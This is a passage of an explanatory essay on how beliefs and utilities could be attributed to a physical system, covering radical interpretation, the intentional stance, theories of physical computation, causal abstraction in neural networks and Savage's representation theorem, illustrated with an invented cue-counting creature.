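# When a Physical System Implements Given Beliefs and Utilities: Mapping Brain States to Decision States

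## What is the problem of reading beliefs and utilities off a physical system?

The standard model in decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, describes an agent with two kinds of number: credences, for how likely the agent takes each possibility to be, and utilities, for how strongly the agent favours each outcome. Physics and neuroscience describe the same agent as particles, cells and currents, and a list of particle positions includes no credences or utilities. The problem is to say what, if anything, is needed beyond all the physical facts about a brain to settle which credences and utilities it holds, and which of its states or events carry them.

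Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the problem with the belief that there is life on other planets. If a person is a large swarm of particles, something about the swarm must make it true that the person believes this. Producing the sounds "there is life on other planets" isn't enough, since a loudspeaker can do that, and it isn't necessary, since a silent person can hold the belief. Something about the swarm must also make the person's degree of belief greater than 0.5 rather than less.

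### Lewis's Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis gave the problem its best-known form. He imagined an interpreter who wants to know a man called Karl but starts with no knowledge of his mind. Lewis described the task as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest."

P includes how Karl moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the masses, charges and fields of all his parts, and his whole physical history. It also includes the causal and counterfactual facts about what depends on what and what would have happened had things gone differently. "The rest" is Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed both in English and in Karl's language, together with the meanings of his sentences. Lewis took belief and desire to come in degrees, with an arbitrary zero and unit for desire. For a creature without language, only the beliefs and desires remain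 to solve for. Schwarz sees no obstacle in such cases, because he thinks many animals have an inner representation of their surroundings that a set of credences usefully models.

Lewis was asking how, and to what extent, the physical facts determine the mental ones, and his all-knowing interpreter only dramatises that question. This is different from asking how we could gather enough evidence about someone's mind. A better brain scanner would help a neuroscientist with the evidence, but it wouldn't answer Lewis's question. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Ali Hossein Khani's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws the same distinction for Lewis's predecessor W. V. O. Quine, who doubted that sentences have determinate meanings to discover.

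Lewis presupposed that two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean. This still allows two different attributions (proposed assignments of credences and utilities) to be equally correct for Karl, so long as both are equally correct for his physical twin. Lewis's statement of the problem left open how much indeterminacy of this kind remains, but he meant his own solution, a set of principles that includes charity towards Karl, to leave little.

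The answer also depends on what P includes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) contrasts Lewis's version with that of Donald Davidson, who had introduced the term "radical interpretation" a year earlier. Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, so two creatures that would act alike in every possible situation must get the same attribution, even if they differ internally. Lewis's interpreter may be able to tell them apart. Chalmers adds a third version, suited to artificial systems, which starts from the algorithm a system is running, its computational states and relevant facts about its environment. We are not given a brain's algorithm, so the step from physics to computation needs its own justification.

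### Credence, utility and choice

In one of Schwarz's examples, someone finds a mushroom that may be a tasty paddy straw or a deadly death cap. Her *credence* in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. She might have credence 0.8 that it is a paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a death cap.

Her *utility* for an outcome is a number representing how strongly she favours it. Suppose a good meal has utility +1, staying hungry −1 and death −100. Like temperatures, these numbers have meaning only relative to a chosen zero and unit. Doubling each number and adding 5 gives 7, 3 and −195, which describe the same preferences.

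The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will result. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and leaving it has an expected utility of −1. On the standard principle that a rational agent picks the option with the greatest expected utility, she should leave it, even though the most likely result of eating it is a good meal. The rescaled utilities give −33.4 for eating and 3 for leaving, so the choice is the same.

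*Bayesian updating* means changing credences in response to new evidence as Bayes' rule requires. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Her credences amount to odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a paddy straw. Suppose she notices a smell that death caps give off twice as often as paddy straws do. She doubles the death cap's side of the odds, making them 4 to 2, and her credence in a paddy straw falls from 0.8 to about 0.67.

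A *policy* is the complete rule for what a system would do after any sequence of inputs, including sequences that never arrive. If a system receives three cues, each of which can be one of two kinds, there are eight possible sequences. A policy specifies a response to each of the eight, though the system receives only one of them on any occasion.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, combine these pieces in a two-part controller for a robot that cannot be sure where it is in an office building. A state estimator takes the old credences, the last action and the new observation, and computes new credences by Bayes' rule. The second part picks an action based only on those credences. (They call only this second part the "policy", but the two parts together yield a policy in the wider sense, from whole histories of input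 to actions.) An engineer who builds such a robot knows where the credences are because she put them there, but nobody can locate a brain's credences that way.

### The counter

An invented creature, the counter, illustrates the problem on a scale small enough to work through by hand. It looks for food buried either to its left or to its right. The two sides are equally likely at the start, and the food never moves. Cues arrive one at a time, each pointing left or right. Each cue is right 80% of the time, independently of the others given where the food is. The counter keeps a running count of left cues minus right cues. A bell rings at a time the counter does not control. If the count is 2 or more when it rings, the counter digs left. If the count is −2 or less, it digs right. Otherwise it leaves.

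A left cue is four times as likely when the food is on the left as when it is on the right (0.8 against 0.2), so by Bayes' rule each left cue multiplies the odds on "left" by 4 and each right cue divides them by 4. At a count of *n* the odds are 4ⁿ to 1, and the matching credence in "left" is 4ⁿ/(4ⁿ + 1). Now let finding food be worth 1, leaving 0 and a failed dig −6. With the credence and these utilities in hand, the expected utilities follow:

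| Count | Odds, left to right | Credence in "left" | Expected utility of digging left | Expected utility of digging right | At the bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 to 16 | 0.06 | −5.59 | 0.59 | digs right |
| −1 | 1 to 4 | 0.2 | −4.6 | −0.4 | leaves |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | leaves |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −4.6 | leaves |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.59 | −5.59 | digs left |

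At a count of 1, digging left is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−6) = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 for leaving. At a count of 2, the credence is 16/17, and digging left is worth 16/17 − 6/17 = 10/17, or about 0.59. The break-even credence is 6/7, or about 0.86, and the creature's credence passes it between counts of 1 and 2. Its rule for digging is exactly the one an expected-utility maximiser with these credences and utilities would follow.

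The count also stands in for the whole past, as a robot's credences do for Kaelbling and colleagues. Two left cues give a count of 2, as do three left cues and one right cue in any order, and the odds are 16 to 1 in both cases. Someone who knew the count would learn nothing more about the food from the full list of cues. The setup is similar to the tiger problem in reinforcement learning, which Sutton and Barto describe in *Partial Observability*. In that problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and sounds come from the tiger's side 85% of the time. The agent can choose to listen for a small penalty, whereas the counter can only wait for its bell.

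Suppose finally that the count is the charge in one cell, which rises a step with every left cue and falls a step with every right one. The most natural reading is then that this charge is the creature's credence about the food. On this reading, the creature has credence 0.8 at one step above neutral and 0.94 at two steps. The reading fits everything the creature does, although a utility of −5 instead of −6 for a failed dig would fit just as well.

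### Three questions in one

The question "Does this cell hold a credence of 0.8 that the food is on the left?" combines three questions, and answering one does not by itself answer the others.

One question is which abstract computation the creature's physical changes carry out. For the counter, the obvious answer is adding and subtracting 1, then comparing the result with 2 and −2. Lewis (1983) gave a real example in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*. A certain hardware state of the Texas Instruments 58C calculator is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of that state's causal role in how that model works. But the stored number is not a belief, because the calculator doesn't take anything to be likely.

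That leaves the question of which states, if any, are credences or utilities. The count is a whole number and a credence is a fraction, so a formula has to link them, but the creature never computes it. Utilities are harder to locate, because no part of the counter stores 1, 0 or −6. If it has utilities at all, they seem to lie in the fixed thresholds, which also reflect the reliability of the cues. Chalmers shows why the kind of attitude matters as much as its object, since believing that a war has broken out is very different from having that war as a goal, even though the proposition is the same.

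The remaining question is what the states are about, which the computation alone cannot settle. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) points out that a thermostat's mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other parts, so the mechanism alone does not make its states beliefs about the heat of the room. Similarly, if the counter's cell were connected to sensors that respond to predators, it would perform the same sums with the same thresholds, but food would play no part. What the states are about must also depend on the creature's connections to the world or on its past.

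### Discovery or stance

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of fact an attribution states. Dennett described the two extremes. On a realist view, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether she has a certain virus. There is a definite internal fact, and observers make better or worse guesses at it. On the opposing view, which he called interpretationism, it is more like asking whether she has style or talent, and a careful answer begins by saying that it depends on one's interests.

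Dennett described a strategy for predicting behaviour, which he called the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. The observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

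The obvious worry is that this counts everything as a believer. The lectern in Dennett's lecture hall behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replied that treating the lectern as a believer gives no predictive power, since everyone already knew it would stay put. But an all-knowing physicist would gain no predictive power from treating *people* as believers either. Dennett has a better answer to this objection. The physicist could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. But if she saw only those movements, she would miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. This pattern is real, and we can identify it by describing people in terms of beliefs and desires.

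The counter does not do especially well on this test. Someone who knows the rule about 2 and −2 can predict every dig without mentioning credence. If the cues became 90% reliable, an agent that knew this would have credence 0.9 at a count of 1 and would start digging there, while the counter would go on leaving. An interpreter can keep attributing beliefs to the counter by adding that it still takes the cues to be 80% reliable, but the interpreter is then choosing the beliefs to fit the behaviour rather than using them to predict it.

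Recent writers disagree about how much of this relativity to accept. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will*, remarks that Dennett's account makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer, and he expects many people to think this goes too far. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) accepts the relativity, arguing that whether a system has agency depends on prior commitments, such as what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal, and that the choice of those commitments is arbitrary. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), part of a mathematical research programme inspired by Dennett, questions whether the method of earlier work, which offered algorithms for distinguishing agents from non-agents, can do so even in principle.

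The dispute matters most when two attributions tie. Dennett allowed that two schemes for interpreting a person might predict behavior about equally well, and better than any others. He thought there may then be no fact about which set of beliefs and desires the person really has, though the tie itself is an objective fact. A strong realist replies that the person still has one particular set, which the predictive strategy fails to detect. If Lewis's presupposition is right, such a realist must explain which physical facts break the tie.

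## When does a physical system implement a computation?

The mathematical theory of computation describes machines and programs in the abstract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, it doesn't cover how an abstract computation relates to a physical system that carries it out. We need to know what it takes for a brain to run one algorithm rather than another before we can ask whether the algorithm it runs has credences and utilities among its states.

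### Two routes to the same state

The simplest answer uses an *implementation function*, which sorts a system's physical states into groups and maps each group to one state of an abstract computation. The system implements the computation if it moves from group to group just as the computation moves from state to state.

Suppose the counter's cell rests at 200 millivolts. Each left cue raises the voltage by about 10 millivolts, and each right cue lowers it by about 10. Our implementation function pairs voltages from 195 to 205 with a count of 0, voltages from 205 to 215 with a count of 1, and so on in both directions.

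Now let the cell stand at 211 millivolts when a left cue arrives. We can work out the resulting count by two routes:

- **Map, then compute.** 211 millivolts corresponds to a count of 1, and adding 1 gives 2.
- **Evolve, then map.** The cue pushes the cell to about 221 millivolts, which corresponds to a count of 2.

The routes agree. If *f* is the implementation function, the general requirement is

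*f*(physical state after the cue) = computational state that follows from *f*(physical state before the cue) and the same cue.

A faulty cell could fail this test. If it were at 207 millivolts and a left cue added only 5, the first route would still give 2, but the second would give 1, because 212 millivolts is in the group for 1. Under this implementation function, the faulty cell doesn't count cues. Another function might suit it better, and the simple account lets us look for one. The problem is that the account places no limit on how strange that function may be.

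### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. The counter is an automaton with 21 states if its cell can hold counts from −10 to 10 and we ignore runs of cues that would take it further.

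Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs Putnam's argument, starting with automata that take no input. Suppose that between 12:00 and 12:07 a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam defended this assumption by arguing that gravitational and electromagnetic signals from some natural clock reach every such system.

We can divide the period into seven one-minute intervals. We call the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute *s*₁, the set for the second minute *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. These sets do not overlap, because no total state recurs. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and must go through the sequence ABABABA. If we pair A with "being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B with "being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock goes through the required sequence. Putnam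 added that the rock's earlier states cause its later ones, since the laws of nature fix how it evolves given the conditions around it.

The method works for any sequence. If the counter receives the cues left, left, right, left, its count goes 0, 1, 2, 1, 2. We can pair the rock's first minute with 0, its second and fourth with 1, and its third and fifth with 2. Under this pairing, the rock passes through the same counts as the creature.

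John Searle (1990) argued similarly, but in less detail, that under the right interpretation the wall behind him implements Wordstar, an early word-processing program. He concluded that computational descriptions depend on an observer and are not part of the physics. If Putnam and Searle were right, it would be true that a brain implements a certain decision algorithm, but we would learn nothing about the brain from this, because a rock would implement the same algorithm and the brain would also implement every rival one.

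Many people first object that "being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" isn't a real physical state. Chalmers chose not to rely on this objection. He doubted that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it, and thought we would need such a line if having a mind is an objective matter.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers's own objection concerns counterfactuals. An automaton's table specifies what follows from each state, including states that don't occur on a given occasion. If the table has A leading to B, then to implement the automaton, a system must be one that *would* move to a state paired with B if it *were* in a state paired with A, however it got there.

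The rock fails this test even for the changes it actually goes through, because a slightly different gust of wind at 12:03 might have sent it into a state outside all seven sets. Putnam's reasoning took the conditions around the rock in each later minute as given, but the earlier state is supposed to bring about the later one without that help. The rock also matches only one run of the automaton, which is defined by the whole table, and has nothing that corresponds to the parts not used in that run. We paired the rock's third minute with a count of 2, and the counter would then have gone to 3 if the next cue had been left. Nothing in our mapping ensures that the rock would have made a matching change.

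Mark Bishop thought this reply relies too heavily on counterfactuals. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends the weaker claim that over a limited period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, the sequence of states it goes through on one run. Someone who thinks a mind depends only on what actually happens in a system could build on that claim. Chalmers acknowledged a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Blocking a currently idle connection makes some counterfactuals false, yet it seems odd that this could change what the system is now experiencing. Both worries look stronger for conscious experience than for credence and utility. We attribute a credence to a system partly to account for what it would do if it received other evidence or had other options, so we should expect facts about those cases to help determine which credence it has.

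Chalmers showed that Putnam's argument can be repaired to meet the demand for counterfactuals, so that demand still lets in too many systems. The repair works for any system with a clock (a part that reliably runs through a fixed series of states) and a dial (a part that stays in whichever of many positions someone puts it). With the dial at position 1, we pair the successive clock states with the automaton's successive states. If some of the automaton's states haven't come up, we move the dial to position 2, start from one of those, and continue until every state has come up. Every counterfactual then comes out true, so the system implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concluded that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

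Inputs help rule out trivial implementations, because a state can then have different successors depending on the input. Putnam accepted that a system can't implement an automaton with inputs and outputs unless it responds to the inputs correctly. But he claimed that any system with the right responses implements the automaton, whatever goes on inside. Chalmers found that this is nearly true, since it holds for any system that has a dial and records all its inputs.

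To see how, imagine a second creature, the list-keeper, which digs exactly when the counter would but stores every cue in order. We pair each list with the number of left cues minus right cues in it, so "left, left, right" is paired with a count of 1. If a left cue comes next, the new list is paired with 2, as the table requires. The same holds for every list and cue, so the list-keeper implements the counter's automaton. (It doesn't need a dial, since cues can take the counter to every count.) But under a different pairing of lists with states, the list-keeper also implements a more elaborate automaton that works out after each cue whether the number of cues so far is prime, and then ignores the result.

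Chalmers gave another argument for the same conclusion. If two finite-state automata give the same responses, both implement the simplest automaton that gives those responses. For the counter, this simplest automaton has one state for each count. It can't have fewer, because any two different counts lead to different digging after some further run of cues. If a creature's mental properties depend only on the simplest automaton sufficient for its behaviour, then two creatures with the same policy have the same mental properties. We must either deny that mental properties depend only on the simplest automaton, or give up finite-state automata as the basis for describing minds.

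### States with separate parts

Chalmers took the second option. A finite-state automaton treats each state as a single unit, though the states of brains and computers have many parts that affect one another. He proposed the *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of components, each with its own rule for how it changes in response to the others and to the input. In a physical implementation, each component must correspond to a separate region of the system, and the rules must hold for every combination of component values. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) relies on the same general idea that a computation mirrors a system's causal structure. One complete proposal for mapping brains to decision algorithms starts from this account.

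Suppose a third creature stores counts from 0 to 3 as a binary number on two switches, a ones switch and a twos switch. Each left cue flips the ones switch, and flips the twos switch only if the ones switch was on before the cue. This is a combinatorial-state automaton with two components, and the way the twos switch depends on the ones switch is part of the computation.

The counter's single cell doesn't implement the version with parts, because both switches would be in the same cell and the rule requires them to be in separate regions. Every change would still come out right if we called the ones switch "on" when the voltage is in the group for 1 or 3, and the twos switch "on" when it's in the group for 2 or 3. Chalmers showed that without some such rule, anything that implements the plain automaton would also implement the version with parts, so the extra structure wouldn't rule out any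 systems.

The list-keeper's trick fails here too. If we give each switch its own copy of the list of cues, we can decode that copy to find whether the switch is on. The account also allows us to put the copies out of step, so that the copy for the ones switch records two left cues and the copy for the twos switch records only one. Both decode as "off", so the count is 0. A left cue should now turn on only the ones switch and make the count 1. But it also adds a second left cue to the copy for the twos switch, which then decodes as "on". Both switches are now on, and the count is 3.

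A false implementation could still qualify if each part of the system recorded the complete contents of every part at every step, which would avoid the mismatch. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length after 100 steps. No realistic system could do this, but its logical possibility still troubled Chalmers. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each type of transition but left the details open.

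*Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation* (Brown, 2012) argues that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations much like the ones Chalmers wanted to avoid. Brown also objects that such an automaton can perform any computation in a single step, which makes it a poor way to represent algorithms. The rule about separate regions may also exclude too much. A computer with virtual memory stores a given value in different places at different times, depending on where it has free space, yet we don't doubt that it is computing.

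Chalmers accepted that most systems implement several computations. The counter's cell, for instance, also tracks whether the number of cues so far is even or odd, because the count and the number of cues are always both even or both odd. Shagrir argues that existing theories allow one system to implement several *complex* automata at once, which could give it several minds if implementing the right automaton is enough to have one. An account of implementation can thus be objective and still assign more than one decision algorithm to the same brain.

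### Function and information

Later accounts try to restrict which systems count as computing. Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account in *Physical Computation* (2015) requires a computing system to be a mechanism with the function of processing its states according to a rule. The rule must be medium-independent, meaning it concerns differences between states and would apply equally to voltages, gears or anything else with enough distinct states. Rocks have no such function, so they do not compute on this account. If the counter's cell exists because counting cues helped its ancestors find food, then counting is one of its functions, but tracking even and odd numbers is not.

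Functions also let us identify mistakes. The faulty cell that moved from 207 to 212 millivolts failed to perform its function, so we can say it miscounted, whereas on the simple mapping account we could only say that it implements some other computation. According to *Review of Physical Computation*, a theory of computation has to account for such errors. A decision algorithm for a brain will also have to allow for them, since brains forget and misjudge.

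In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Oron Shagrir defends a semantic view on which having a function isn't enough for a system to compute. Laptops and nervous systems compute because they have semantic properties, meaning roughly that their states are about something, whereas stomachs and hurricanes lack such properties and don't compute. On this view, we couldn't settle which computation a brain performs without also settling what its states are about.

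*The Physical Signature of Computation* (Anderson and Piccinini, 2024) keeps the idea of a mapping but adds physical constraints to it, and calls the result the robust mapping account. The main constraint, *physical-computational equivalence*, requires that as the system evolves, its physical states carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states we pair with them.

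This constraint counts against the rock. If we know only that the counter is at 2, we can't tell whether it will go to 1 or 3 next. But if we know that the rock is in its third-minute state, we can tell which counts came before and which will follow, because we wrote the whole run into the mapping. The list-keeper seems to fail for a similar reason, since its list shows every count it has passed through, which the present count alone doesn't. If so, the constraint rules out a false implementation that Chalmers could rule out only by turning to automata with parts.

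It's less clear whether brains would meet the information constraint. A neuron's exact condition often carries traces of its earlier activity, so a strict reading might exclude cells that count perfectly well. Anderson and Piccinini's book deals with biological computation largely through a version of the mechanistic account, which leaves open how far the information constraint alone can account for it. Marcin Miłkowski also wants an account of computation to include mechanisms, but his *Mapping Robustly, Mechanisms Out* argues that the book's requirement of medium-independence seems redundant.

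### Matching interventions

Suppose a patch of the counter's skin glows more brightly as the count rises, but the glow has no effect on digging. An observer could pair each level of brightness with a count, and the pairing would fit every run. She has to intervene to find out that the glow isn't the count. If she brightens the patch to the level for 2 while the cell is at 0, the creature leaves when the bell rings. If she instead raises the cell to 220 millivolts, the creature digs left.

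Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build their account of implementation on tests like this. They describe both the physical system and the computation as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for how each depends on others. They then require the following equality for every intervention in a chosen set:

map(result of intervening on the system) = result of the matching intervention on the computation.

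Causal abstraction applies the two-route test to interventions on the system. Chalmers's counterfactuals already suggested this approach, because they had to hold however a state came about. Causal abstraction makes explicit which interventions count and what each one corresponds to.

Geiger and colleagues use a task from psychology as an example. A child sees two shapes and then two faces, and should say "yes" if both pairs contain identical items or both contain different items. The natural algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results.

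A small artificial neural network can implement this algorithm without a unit for "same shape". One unit computes the first shape's value minus the second's, another computes the reverse, and both replace negative results with zero. Both units output zero exactly when the shapes are the same, so the pair represents that variable. Geiger and his collaborators couldn't find such a grouping of units in a network that had learned the task from examples. They did find the algorithm after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activity, so that each variable became a combination of many units.

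Once we allow redescriptions of this kind, we have to decide how far they may go. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares the shapes in one part and works out the final answer in another, directly from all four items. No part of it compares the faces, but we can recover that comparison from the other two results, since the faces are the same exactly when the answer is "yes" for matching shapes or "no" for different ones. To set the shape comparison to "different" without changing the recovered face comparison, an experimenter would have to hold the first part at "different" and also rewire the second to depend only on the faces. On their account, this circuit implements the natural algorithm relative to a class of redescriptions that permits this one. Similarly, a brain might have credences that we can recover from its states by a formula, although no part of it computes them.

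### When the mapping may be anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if we place no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any neural network that solves the task, under some fairly mild conditions. The network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, and setting the activity of any one layer must be enough to produce any output. The set of possible inputs must be countable, and no two inputs may produce the same activity in any layer.

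That last condition makes the theorem less surprising. If different inputs always produce different activity, every layer contains a full record of the input, just as the list-keeper does. A sufficiently complicated mapping can decode that record and compute what the algorithm's variables should be. Sutter and colleagues have in effect rebuilt the list-keeper argument for systems with many parts, and it still holds when we intervene on the system instead of only observing it.

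They also tested how easily such mappings can be learned. They used a reversible function to translate a layer's activity into new coordinates, some of which stood for a variable in the algorithm. They ran the network on one input, replaced the coordinates for that variable with their values from a different input, translated everything back and let the network finish. The score was the percentage of cases in which the network's output matched the algorithm's after the same swap. They compared three kinds of mapping: one that used individual units unchanged, a linear mapping similar to a rotation, and a non-linear mapping that was a neural network.

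Sutter and colleagues trained small three-layer networks to compare two pairs with more than 99% accuracy. With the linear mapping, the score for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the comparisons happen earlier. The non-linear mapping scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so it gave no such evidence about where the comparisons happen. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex mapping scored over 80%. One algorithm, which required a copy of the entire first item as an intermediate step, stayed around 50% with all three kinds of mapping. They attributed this to the limited capacity of their non-linear mapping, since the information did seem to be present in the network.

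Their other experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task is to complete a sentence that mentions two people and breaks off just before naming which of them receives something from the other. The proposed algorithm has an intermediate variable for the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear mapping matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer mapping scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. The linear mapping came close to that score only once training was complete.

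The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the results for random networks. Those results are possible because the mapping determines which activity the intervention puts back into the network. A powerful enough mapping can produce whatever activity will drive the remaining layers to the right answer. In that case the mapping has learned the task and the network only transmits the answer.

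The obvious limit is to allow only linear mappings. This would exclude most such cases, but it may also exclude genuine implementations. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the symbols in a clearly non-linear form. Brains may not use linear codes either. Sutter and colleagues concluded that without linearity, we have no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive notion of implementation, arguing that even a strange mapping correctly predicts the result of every intervention the algorithm describes, but they add that some true claims of implementation explain nothing.

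They judge whether a mapping explains a system by whether it generalises. If a child has a general method for comparing pairs, she should be able to use it when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down. A mapping that describes her method should also work for the arrows without being refitted. Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the language models. The mapping scored low when the names in the test sentences did not appear in the sentences used to fit it.

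Generalisation is a useful test, but the list-keeper shows that it isn't sufficient. "Left cues minus right cues" is a short rule that works for lists of any length, so a mapping based on it will handle new lists perfectly. But this mapping does the counting itself, whereas the mapping for the original counter only has to read a voltage. A limit on the mapping should therefore take into account how much of the computation the mapping performs, as well as whether it holds in new cases. This matters for credences because a formula that turns internal states into probabilities can also perform more or less of the computation. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary with the type of system and with what we want to explain. A realist who thinks a brain has one definite set of credences, whatever we want to explain about it, would need a restriction that does not depend on our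 explanatory aims.

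## Can choices alone settle what a system believes and values?

The counter and the list-keeper store different things, but they dig in exactly the same circumstances. The counter's choices fit more than one attribution of credences and utilities. We therefore can't read both off its policy and ignore how it works inside, although several theorems in decision theory seem to allow this by deriving credences and utilities from preferences.

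### Two readings of the counter

So far we have assumed that the counter takes its cues to be right 80% of the time and that a failed dig has a utility of −6. To see which other assumptions would fit, let *r* be the reliability the counter attributes to its cues, and let −*L* be the utility of a failed dig. Finding food still has a utility of 1, and leaving has a utility of 0.

Each left cue multiplies the odds on "left" by *k* = *r*/(1 − *r*), so at a count of *n* the odds are *k*ⁿ to 1. The expected utility of digging left is then

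(*k*ⁿ − *L*)/(*k*ⁿ + 1),

which is positive exactly when *k*ⁿ is greater than *L*. The counter digs at a count of 2 and leaves at a count of 1. An expected-utility maximiser does the same if *L* lies between *k* and *k*². (At either limit, digging and leaving tie at one of the two counts.)

| Assumed reliability | *k* | Costs that fit | Example cost | Credence in "left" at 1 and 2 | Expected utility of digging left at 1 and 2 |
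|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | between 4 and 16 | 6 | 0.8 and 0.94 | −0.4 and 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 9 | between 9 and 81 | 30 | 0.9 and 0.99 | −2.1 and 0.62 |

The same reasoning covers digging right, and higher counts strengthen the case for digging. The two readings therefore make the same prediction for every sequence of cues the creature could receive, so observing it for longer wouldn't tell them apart. A creature that trusts its cues more but also dreads failure more will wait for the same amount of evidence as one that trusts them less and dreads failure less.

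Knowing the utilities wouldn't settle what the creature believes either. Any disutility between 9 and 16 for a failed dig fits both reliabilities. Even if we knew it was 12, the creature could still believe its cues are right anywhere from about 78% to 92% of the time.

We might prefer the first reading because the cues really are right 80% of the time. But that assumes a creature's beliefs tend to match its surroundings, which is a principle for choosing between attributions and doesn't come from the choices themselves.

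### What Savage's theorem proves

The counter can only dig left, dig right or leave, but suppose we could also offer it bets. At a count of 2, we let it choose between a bet that gives it a worm if the food is on the left and a bet that gives it a worm if a spinning wheel stops in its painted part. The prize is the same in both bets, so only the probabilities should matter. If the paint covers 96% of the wheel, a creature with credence 0.94 that the food is on the left will bet on the wheel, and a creature with credence 0.99 will bet on the food. We could measure the creature's credence by changing the painted share until it is indifferent between the bets. We could then measure its utilities by varying the prizes.

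Frank Ramsey worked out a method of this general kind in the 1920s. In *Ramsey's representation theorem*, Bradley (2004) argues that we should understand Ramsey's result as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief. Leonard Savage published the best-known later version in 1954. He began with sets of *states* (ways the world might be), *consequences* (outcomes the agent might care about) and *acts*. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. For example, "dig left" gives food if the food is on the left and a failed dig if it is on the right.

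Savage's theorem is an example of a *representation theorem*. It says that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, there are a probability function *p* and a utility function *u* such that the agent weakly prefers act *f* to act *g* exactly when

Σ *p*(*s*)*u*(*f*(*s*)) ≥ Σ *p*(*s*)*u*(*g*(*s*)),

where each sum runs over the states *s*. (This is the version for finitely many states. Savage's own proof needs infinitely many.) Only one probability function will do, and the utilities are fixed apart from their zero and unit.

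Some of the axioms concern consistency. The agent must be able to compare any two acts, and if she prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, she must prefer *f* to *h*. If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that state must not affect her preference between them. Other axioms concern the range of available acts. Savage required an act for every way of assigning consequences to states, including "constant acts" that lead to the same consequence in every state. The counter has only three options, far fewer than this requires, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

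The uniqueness claim also assumes that we represent the agent as maximising expected utility and give each consequence the same utility in every state. Savage's axioms ensure that the agent *ranks* consequences in the same order in every state, but not that a worm is worth the same amount to her in every state, and no further bets of this kind could show that it is.

### Other ways to represent the same preferences

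Suppose a version of the counter starts with credence 0.2 that the food is on the left. It also cares four times as much about what happens when the food is on the left. Finding food is then worth 4 and a failed dig −24, compared with 1 and −6 when the food is on the right. It assumes its cues are correct 80% of the time.

Its initial odds on "left" are 1 to 4. Two left cues multiply them by 16, to 4 to 1, which is a credence of 0.8. Digging left is then worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2, and the creature digs. After only one left cue its credence is 0.5, digging left is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1, and it leaves. Like the counter, it also digs right at a count of −2 and leaves at a count of −1.

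The wheel can't reveal this creature's actual credence. Before any cues arrive, a bet that pays a worm if the food is on the left is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to it. If the paint covers a share *w* of the wheel, the bet on the wheel is worth *w* × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.6*w*. The two bets are equally good when *w* is 0.5, so we would conclude that its credence in "left" was 0.5, when by hypothesis it was 0.2.

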